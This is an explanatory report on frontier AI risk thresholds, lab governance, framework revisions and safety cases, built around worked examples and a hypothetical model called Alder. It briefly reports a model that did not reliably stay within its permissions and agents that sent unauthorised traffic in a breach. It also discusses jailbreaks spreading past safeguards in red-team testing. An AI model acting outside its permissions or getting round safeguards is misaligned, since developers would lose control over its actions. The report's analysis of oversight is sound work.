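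| For every 1,000 models | Test misses 30% | Test misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 30 | 10 |
| Safe models that pass | 810 | 810 |
| Chance that a model that passed is dangerous | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Harm if no model that passed gets safeguards | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of safeguards for every model that passed | 1,680 | 1,640 |

With the weaker test, the company should add safeguards whether the model passes or fails, so testing would help only if the company needed the result for something else, such as choosing which safeguards to build. A pass would justify not adding safeguards only if the test missed fewer than about 16.5% of dangerous models.

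The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows, including the starting figure of 10%, which is a guess. A modest change to that figure can reverse the decision. Someone who started at 5% would put the chance of danger after the weaker test at 1.7% and conclude that safeguards weren't worth the cost. Two careful experts could therefore accept the same test result and costs but disagree about what to do.

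The miss rate is no better known. To measure it directly, testers would need a collection of models already known to be dangerous, so they could count how many the test missed. Developers have few such models, if any.

Catastrophic harm makes both problems worse. The figure of 100 is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 dangerous models would cause 100 units of harm and one would cause a million. Average harm rises to about 1,100, and safeguards become worthwhile when the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 0.18%. Even the better test leaves that chance well above 0.18%. To justify going without safeguards, a test would have to miss fewer than about 1.5% of dangerous models, and demonstrating this would require trying the test on about 200 dangerous models without a miss.

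The example also leaves out the option of waiting. After the model passes the weaker test, the developer could run a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests erred independently, a second pass would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to 1.2%. Including cases where the second test flags the model, testing again would save about 0.7 units on average compared with adding safeguards at once, so it would be worthwhile if the combined loss from the test and the delay were smaller than that. But tests often share errors. If the first test missed the danger because of a weak prompt, repeating it with the same prompt would add very little information.

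Real safeguards are imperfect and expensive. At a 3.6% risk, they would need to prevent at least 56% of the harm to justify their cost. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced alongside its work on Astra has a computing overhead of about 20%.

### Rules for doubtful cases

Since they can't fill in such a calculation with any confidence, developers and regulators use simpler rules that lean towards caution.

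One decision rule is to keep a safety margin. Suppose a company believes that a model would be dangerous if it succeeded at a task half the time. In 100 runs, the model succeeds 30 times, so its true rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. The testers also expect better prompts and tools to add 15 points within a few months of release. That brings the estimate to 55%, which is above the 50% threshold, so the company should act now. More runs would shrink the 10-point allowance for sampling error, but not the 15-point allowance for better prompts and tools, which depends on how quickly users find them.

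The EU's Code of Practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, calls for margins that cover this kind of later improvement, weak elicitation, and the chance that users get around safeguards. Developers often leave out such margins, though Google DeepMind and OpenAI are partial exceptions. Google DeepMind has used "alert thresholds", scores on early-warning tests that prompt a response before a model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do and says it applies "appropriate safety margins", but doesn't say how large they are.

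Another rule comes from British workplace safety law and requires companies to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues write that regulators usually pair this rule with two fixed limits. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

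ALARP would probably change the answer in the second version of the worked example. At a 1.2% risk, safeguards costing 2 units prevent 1.2 units of expected harm. They fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a cost about 1.7 times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If the company had to spend up to three times the expected benefit, it would add safeguards at any risk above 0.67%. Critics complain that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. A more basic problem for frontier AI is that nobody has set the upper and lower limits.

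The rule developers have used in public is to treat a threshold as crossed when they cannot show that it hasn't been. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that, in internal tests, the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger of the two sets of protections it had implemented by then. It applied ASL-3 anyway as a "precautionary and provisional action", leaving open a return to the lower level if later tests supported it. The protections included classifiers that screened for weapons-related content and tighter security for the model's weights.

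OpenAI followed the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Under the 2025 framework, a High classification in cybersecurity requires strong security and safeguards against misuse, and large-scale internal use also requires safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, Help Net Security reported that the company was following its 2025 approach to biology. Further tests confirmed the Critical classification within about three weeks.

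This rule gives developers a good reason to test well, since a developer that learns little from its tests must pay for safeguards. It also lets developers protect the public without waiting for a slow laboratory trial. However, it produces many false alarms. In the worked example, 810 of the 840 models that passed the weaker test were safe but would still receive safeguards. Those safeguards would probably block some legitimate users' requests.

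The rule also requires a company to decide how small a remaining risk must be to count as ruled out, because no test can reduce the chance of danger to zero. Most people would probably say that doubt remains at 3.6%, but they might disagree at 0.1%. None of the three precautionary classifications came with a published figure.

A company must also rule out the next level up. Anthropic said it had ruled out ASL-4 for Claude Opus 4, but Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic's policy no longer included the detailed ASL-4 warning-sign tests that the 2023 version had promised. Outsiders therefore had little basis for checking the claim. The pressure on such judgements grows at higher levels, because a company that can't rule out High must add safeguards, but may have to halt development if it can't rule out Critical.

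### Vague wording

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that thresholds be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same answer. This is a useful standard, but most current thresholds would probably not meet it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) accepts that "meaningful uplift" in biology refers to a real concern, but argues that the phrase lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

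Microsoft defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework as offering flexibility while the science is young. This argument has some merit, because a fixed score can become outdated when testers improve their methods, and a company may train its model with the score in mind. A precise threshold can also give warning too late. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is unusually exact. It requires a model to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. An auditor could check this, but only after months of acceleration. OpenAI therefore pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, but this is much harder to define.

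A company can set thresholds in advance and still keep some flexibility. OpenAI already sets scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and then makes a "holistic judgment" using all the evidence. If it published those scores and explained each departure from them, readers could tell whether new evidence or convenience had changed its mind. Alder's developer could commit to treating the threshold as crossed whenever the upper end of the interval exceeded 10 points. Experts would then agree on whether Alder had crossed the threshold, even if some thought 10 was the wrong number.

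### Adding up the risks

Judging each risk separately can lead a company to reject safeguards that are worth having. Suppose a model poses five dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and one set of safeguards costing 2 units would prevent all five. Each danger has an expected harm of 1 unit, so the safeguards never seem worth their cost when the company considers one danger at a time. Together, the dangers have an expected harm of 5 units, which is more than the safeguards cost. Expected harms add in this way whether or not the dangers are related. The chance that at least one danger occurs does depend on how they are related, and is about 4.9% if they are independent and 1% if they always occur together.

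Without an overall limit on risk, a company could make almost any risk look acceptable by dividing it into enough parts. Regulators in other industries have had to deal with this problem. Koessler and colleagues describe how the United States once set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure in a rocket launch. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits.

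Risks also accumulate across releases. Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. If each new model adds one percentage point of risk over the previous one and the company allows two, every release passes, yet ten releases add ten points. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology and Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI avoid this drift because they are fixed. Competitors' models change, and Koessler and colleagues warn that using them as a baseline could lead each company to act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

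Adding all risks together isn't realistic. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI may cause deaths, financial losses, discrimination and a loss of public trust, which have no natural common unit. It's also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to fail a model whose other risks are low. But a company can still add up risks it already measures in the same terms, such as deaths from biological and chemical attacks.

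### Who sets the limit

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, those that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely, to one per billion flight-hours. AI developers, unlike airlines and aircraft makers, choose their own limits. California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both call for thresholds but largely let developers set them.

The strongest objection is that a developer doesn't bear most of the harm. In the worked example, safeguards were worthwhile above a 2% risk because the calculation counted all 100 units of harm. If the company expected to bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits or lost business, safeguards would save it money only above a 20% risk, which is twice the risk the model posed before testing.

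Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a risk limit in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. That protection weakens if the company can revise the limit as its models approach it. OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because its models were nearing or crossing thresholds that date largely from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There may be good technical reasons for the changes, but OpenAI is rewriting limits on its own conduct. Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits, and Anterola and colleagues fear that weak thresholds at one company will push others to match them.

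The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation regulators have good accident statistics and aircraft perform a fairly narrow range of tasks. Regulators also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the annual probability that authorities accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues still consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, since the decision involves weighing lives against benefits on behalf of the public.

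Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all companies would measure in the same way, with each company free to set stricter rules of its own. Their results suggest that a numerical limit on harm will not be workable in biology for some time, because nobody could yet show whether a model met it. A regulator could still require every developer to use the same baseline, core tests and burden of proof. Two companies with results like Alder's would then at least have to reach the same conclusion about whether their models had crossed the threshold.

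## Who decides inside the company, and what they have decided

When OpenAI or Amazon concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, the result goes to different people at each company, with different powers to object. Most developers publish little about who these people are or what happens when they disagree.

### From the test report to the signature

OpenAI describes these roles in unusual detail in an appendix to its 2025 Preparedness Framework. Before a release, staff compile a Capabilities Report, which gives the test results and anything that affects how to interpret them. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and the protection against each, presents evidence that the protections work and assesses the remaining risk. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is meant to keep its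 requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group cannot block a release. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes every final decision and may do so without the group's participation. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who opposes a release may be opposing the person who decides whether to reappoint them.

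Other employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, and can report a suspected breach of the framework, but they can't stop a release either.

The board can overrule the chief executive by reversing a decision or ordering a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval that extends to halting releases. The campaign considers this a critical responsibility that OpenAI's non-profit parent kept. But the 2025 framework does not require the committee to see a decision before it takes effect, and reversing a decision achieves less once people are using the model. In its account from November 2026, OpenAI likewise says only that the advisory group may review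 the company's determinations and that the committee may oversee them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses developers' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group. The group could then block a release, but it still wouldn't be independent, because leadership could replace its members after a year. The change would also make responsibility less clear, since the group would share the blame for any release it allowed. A narrower rule would leave the decision with the chief executive, who would have to explain any decision against the group's advice to the board in writing before release.

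In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. It also makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the 2025 roles still applied.

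At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer signs alongside the chief executive. The second signature is a check if the officer can refuse to sign without losing the job. In most cases, however, the board sees a risk report only after both executives have committed to it.

At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve the safety case for a model that has reached a threshold, but outsiders don't know which person answers for the decision.

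Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) requires any test result above a threshold to go to the senior vice-president of the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the planned protections and review evidence about them before deciding whether to release the model. The senior vice-president probably knows the model best, but also has a strong interest in releasing it.

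### How the written frameworks score

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, divides good practice into 65 criteria in four groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs its decisions.

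The researchers scored every company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm commitments. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. Each group of criteria counts for a quarter of the overall score.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
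|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies could probably close much of it quickly because steps such as writing down who may challenge a decision don't require a scientific breakthrough.

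Few frameworks make a specific executive responsible for risk, and the median score on this measure was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, scored 0%. Seven of the twelve also scored 0% for involving internal auditors, and none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. The study found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. It notes that independent oversight of this kind helps prevent commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

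Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI comes entirely from its governance score, which reflects how well it documents its decision-making. Without governance, OpenAI would average about 33% and Anthropic 29%. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, and the criteria come from a scheme whose lead author is one of the study's researchers.

A bigger limitation is that the study scored documents, so a company's score depends on how detailed its policy is, not on how carefully it acts. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its tests, even though its framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results. Some scores are also out of date. Anthropic was one of four companies to earn the top score of 50% for commitments to halt development, but it has since dropped the pledge that earned it that score.

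### Three questions for OpenAI

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a test that doesn't require 65 criteria. They want every developer to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

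For an organisation deciding whether to use a model, they reduce this to who checked it, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome.

They accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others could measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped anything can pass by admitting it. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. The number of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops could reflect either careful supervision or poor work earlier in the process.

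OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is an example from a company with relatively detailed rules. Its framework made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for checking the model, and outside organisations such as Irregular also tested it. OpenAI gave dates for its main findings. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to name the group's members, or to say how often leadership has rejected the group's advice or changed a plan because of it.

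The chief executive could have stopped the release, and the board could have reversed it. OpenAI also paused some work on Astra in August 2026 and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that OpenAI can stop when its leadership wants to, but not that anyone could stop a release that leadership was determined to make. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this kind of arrangement with Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to halt the factory and nobody may punish them for it.

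No outsider has such power to stop a release at OpenAI. The organisations that signed up for embedded evaluation in November can look and report. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, for instance, is allowed to explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The chief executive can designate somebody else to make the decision, so the framework alone doesn't show who accepted the risk of a particular model. The Frontier Governance Framework makes two companies responsible for legal compliance, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be able to explain the decision later.

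Rosenbacke and colleagues' question about speed is the hardest to answer. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical classification 25 days after its first warning. Two days later it started releasing the model, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI had begun strengthening its safeguards weeks earlier, so this timing doesn't prove that it rushed. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want OpenAI to publish how long the model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and which checks had to be complete before the next step.

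Their main worry is "review debt", the unresolved findings that a company carries from one model into the next. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

The proposal could lead executives who expect to see their names beside every decision to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and would judge the quality of the process rather than the outcome. Their fifty historical precedents, from football referees to quarantine, illustrate their argument but can't establish that the same measures would work at an AI company. Another reason for caution is that three of them also work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way. Still, a company could answer the questions in a few pages, and a count of decisions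 changed after a challenge would provide information about its conduct that a score for its policy can't.

### Four release decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners for defensive security work instead of releasing it to the public. Its stated reason was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The model's success that month on AISI's range The Last Ones supports that reason, but this result didn't necessarily prompt the decision.

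OpenAI published more detail about its decisions on GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments, that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. On September 1 OpenAI announced that further tests had confirmed the classification. It then released the model but restricted its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company's stated reason was that a model at this level needs stronger safeguards.

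With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI instead shelved a public release planned for October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. In November OpenAI cited only its general safety standards. Astra's Critical classification concerned what the model could do on request, but the concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it might act outside its permissions without being asked. Restricting a few cyber functions might not have prevented that.

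Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. A launch is harder to interpret than a delay because very different events inside the company could have led to it. Testers might have found nothing alarming, or found a dangerous ability that safeguards then contained. An executive might also have overruled an objection. A system card can narrow these possibilities, but the company writes it and can leave out objections it rejected.

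### What a decision reveals about a test

A test caused a decision if a different result would have led the company to decide differently. Outsiders can't rerun events to find out, but they can check whether the result came before the decision, whether an existing rule called for that decision, and whether something else could explain it.

For Astra, the first two checks suggest that the test led to the restrictions. The worrying results came before the restrictions, and the 2025 framework already required safeguards for a Critical model. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards in August: the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. Nobody outside the company can say how strict the restrictions would have been with only one of these reasons.

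The existing rule was also incomplete, because the framework described security controls in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Axios reported that the company was still rewriting it eleven days after its first warning about Astra. OpenAI therefore had to work out Critical safeguards while preparing to release the first model that needed them. The test result can explain why OpenAI added protections, but it doesn't show how the company decided that those particular protections were sufficient.

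The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to trace to a published rule. The 2025 framework sets thresholds for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for how reliably a model stays within its limits. OpenAI has said it strengthened its alignment requirements after July, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, describes a framework for the written safety arguments it wants before training continues as still in progress. Outsiders couldn't look up the standard the model had missed. The Hugging Face incident had also brought OpenAI intense public scrutiny, which gave it another reason to be careful.

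Even so, the stated reason is fairly believable. OpenAI would have had little to gain by inventing it, because a company loses money by holding back a finished model and hurts its reputation by admitting that the model fell short of its safety standards.

Without this sort of detail, readers can learn little from a decision about what the test found or whether it mattered. Suppose a company restricts 90% of models that fail a test, but also 50% of models that pass, perhaps because it is short of computing power. If half its models fail, then out of every 100 models it restricts 45 that failed and 25 that passed. A restricted model therefore has a 64% chance of having failed. If the two groups are otherwise alike, and failing a test never makes the company less cautious, it would have restricted 25 of those 45 failed models even if they had passed. The test changed the outcome for only the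 other 20.

A record made before the decision would help show whether a test affected it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop or reverse it, and what happened afterwards. The public would see a summary, while an independent supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names so that junior staff could object without being penalised. If the record showed that a company was planning a full release on Monday but switched to a limited one after a test on Thursday, readers would have good reason to think the test changed the decision.

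### Rules that the company can rewrite

A rule linking test results to release decisions applies only as long as the company keeps it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, so the chief executive can change rules that are meant to limit the chief executive's own decisions.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before its models reached the level below. It changed that commitment in 2025, and the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4 lacked the promised ASL-4 tests. SaferAI's researchers scored the May 2025 version and also found that it didn't specify how secure or well protected an ASL-4 model would have to be.

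This flexibility is defensible because a level defined years in advance may describe the wrong dangers. But a company that waits to define the next level until its models approach it already knows what it would lose under a strict definition.

xAI had the same problem. Its draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Without the thresholds, xAI no longer had to explain how it had responded to a model that exceeded them, though this doesn't prove that it removed them because of Grok 4.

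OpenAI narrowed its framework differently when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The first version had set a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would address the risk through limits on political campaigning and investigations into covert influence operations. The commentator thezvi agreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society would also have to respond, but replied that this didn't "get OpenAI off the hook".

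OpenAI took up manipulation again a year later in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The EU's Code of Practice treats harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess, and OpenAI now lists it as one of four systemic risks. The company still describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. But it can't remove manipulation from this legal document as easily as it removed persuasion from its own policy.

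Anthropic made a more consequential change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. In place of the pledge, it committed to regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

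The new policy no longer calls for a pause in a close race, which is when a pause may matter most. If three companies are level, none has a significant lead, so under this rule none would pause, even if all three thought it wise. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies could sign commitments to stop that take effect only once a set number of developers have joined, as some treaties do. Anthropic's new policy does contain one check on arguments about rivals, which is the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

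OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI reasons that a rival's release could raise the risk everywhere and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

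SaferAI's researchers found a similar clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy. They object that such clauses tie a company's safety standards to industry practice rather than to a fixed level of risk.

Remaining stricter than a rival also provides only limited protection. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 60% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 95%. If every attacker tries both systems and the results are independent, 43% get past at least one. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until they stopped only 70%, they would still be stricter than the rival's, but 58% of attackers would get past at least one system. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might rule out that change, but OpenAI would itself decide whether an extra 15 percentage points was a meaningful increase.

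Publishing revisions gives outsiders a chance to argue about them. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with its 2025 framework, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework requires it to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. SaferAI's researchers note that without such records, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment. But a revision can already be in force by the time the public reads about it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to go further by making its thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders and committing to notify the authorities when a model crosses one.

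## Written arguments that a system is safe enough

Critics can argue much more easily with the written justification that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires than with a score. When 30 novices succeed with Alder and 18 without it, critics can dispute only the count. But if Alder's developer writes that the model is safe to release because its safeguards keep novices from getting this help, a critic can ask whether the safeguards will work as well on the public as they did in testing, or whether novices were the right people to worry about. If a named executive has signed the claim, that executive has to answer these questions.

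### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers write several kinds of document about a model's risks, and these differ in how much the writer has to prove.

| | System card | Risk report | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Company staff | Company staff; at Anthropic, two executives approve it | The developer, ideally with a separate reviewer |
| Main readers | The public | At Anthropic, the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the public | Whoever makes the decision, such as executives, a board or a regulator |
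| Timing | With a release | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Before a major decision, with later revisions |
| Burden of proof | Often none, because readers draw their own conclusions from the results | The company gives its own view of the risk, whether or not a release depends on it | The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise |

(The EU's Code of Practice adds a model report, which goes to the regulator.)

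The writer of a system card can report a company's tests accurately without believing that the company is careful enough. According to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson was the lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra. He resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards, saying that the companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough".

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They spread to other industries after a series of accidents made people doubt that following design rules was enough to make a system safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sets out how AI developers could use them, and major reports, including the International AI Safety Report, draw on that paper to define "safety case".

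A safety case can be divided into four parts. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, and the objectives define "safe enough". The arguments are the reasons to believe the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those reasons. The objectives have to describe an outcome, so a company can't meet them by showing that it ran the best available tests. If it argues that it followed its own safety framework, it must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

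In their illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. No company could show by observation alone that its risk is below this threshold, because that would take about 30 million years without such an event. The company would have to combine several larger probabilities, such as the chance that somebody attempts an attack and the chance that the safeguards fail, and defend the reasoning that connects them.

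### A safety case for Alder

The simplest safety case is that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, which Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. Alder's developer can't make this argument because the model's estimated gap is 12 points and could be as large as 24, while the company has set its limit at 10. The company therefore has to argue that its safeguards keep the danger below that limit.

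The company first writes its top claim: "With its current safeguards, Alder raises novices' chance of completing the core steps of making a biological weapon by less than 10 percentage points." It limits the claim to the version on its own servers and to the next 12 months. The claim lapses earlier if the company retrains the model, weakens the filters or releases the weights.

Next, the company needs to estimate how many novices could get past the safeguards. Suppose it recruits 200 novices, gives each two weeks to get the forbidden help from the protected model, and three succeed. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 4.3%. The company also raises the laboratory trial's upper limit from 24 points to 30, to allow for a year of better prompts and tools. If at most 4.3% of novices get the help, and it raises their chance of success by at most 30 points, the average gain across all novices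 is no more than 1.3 points.

That calculation assumes people who get past the safeguards benefit about as much as anyone else would. They might be unusually capable and benefit more. But even if Alder turned certain failure into certain success for each of them, the average gain would be 4.3 points, which is still below the limit.

The company's argument now has five sub-claims, all of which must hold:

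| Sub-claim | Evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory trial covers the kind of help that matters most | Threat models from staff and outside biologists | A realistic route to a weapon that the trial left out |
| Without safeguards, Alder adds at most 30 points | The trial's upper limit of 24, plus 6 for later improvements | A new trial with a clearly larger gap |
| At most 4.3% of novices can get past the safeguards on their own | 3 successes among 200 novices | A much higher rate in a larger or longer test |
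| Novices can't simply copy a working jailbreak from somebody else | Drills that time how fast the company finds and closes new jailbreaks | A jailbreak that spreads before the company closes it |
| Nobody outside the company can run Alder without its safeguards | A security review | Theft of the weights |

The two test results support the figures of 30 points and 4.3%, but the argument depends most on the sub-claim about copying. The 200 novices attacked Alder before its release, when nobody had posted a jailbreak for it online, so each had to find their own. After release, one skilled person could publish a method that everyone else could follow. The public competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models suggests that many people will look for one.

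If a red-teamer writes up such a method and 20 of 50 new novices get past the safeguards with it, the average gain could be as large as 12 points (40% of 30), and the company could no longer support its top claim. It would have to block the method, test again and perhaps restrict access in the meantime. A fast repair would help only if it came before attackers got what they needed. If the company takes five days to close a jailbreak and a novice can collect a full set of instructions in one day, the drills provide very little support for the safety case.

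Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state how confident they are in each claim and in the conclusion, which is useful because small doubts add up. If the company is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 77% confident that all five hold. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, it would need about 99% confidence in each. If it is only 60% confident that novices can't copy a jailbreak, better evidence about the other four sub-claims can't raise its confidence in the whole argument above 60%.

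### What safety cases are good for, and where they can mislead

Buhl and colleagues favor safety cases mainly because writing out each step helps developers and outsiders find mistakes. In Alder's case, the most serious weakness appeared only when the company had to explain why it could draw conclusions about the public from a test on 200 people. Buhl and colleagues also value the flexibility of safety cases. If a regulator requires particular tests, they may be out of date within a year, but a safety case lets each developer choose the methods that suit its system, so long as it can defend them.

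There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but this is weak support because the accidents that safety cases guard against are rare, so practitioners would seldom find out if they were wrong.

Critics also worry that safety cases suit mature technologies better than AI. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that a safety engineer normally begins by drawing a boundary around the system and describing the conditions in which it will operate. Engineers also usually concentrate on harm from intended use. Alder's case, however, was about deliberate misuse from the start, and Alder's users can connect its system to tools the company has never seen. Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately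 raises unsolved scientific questions. He thinks they are the same questions researchers study in agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are and how they behave.

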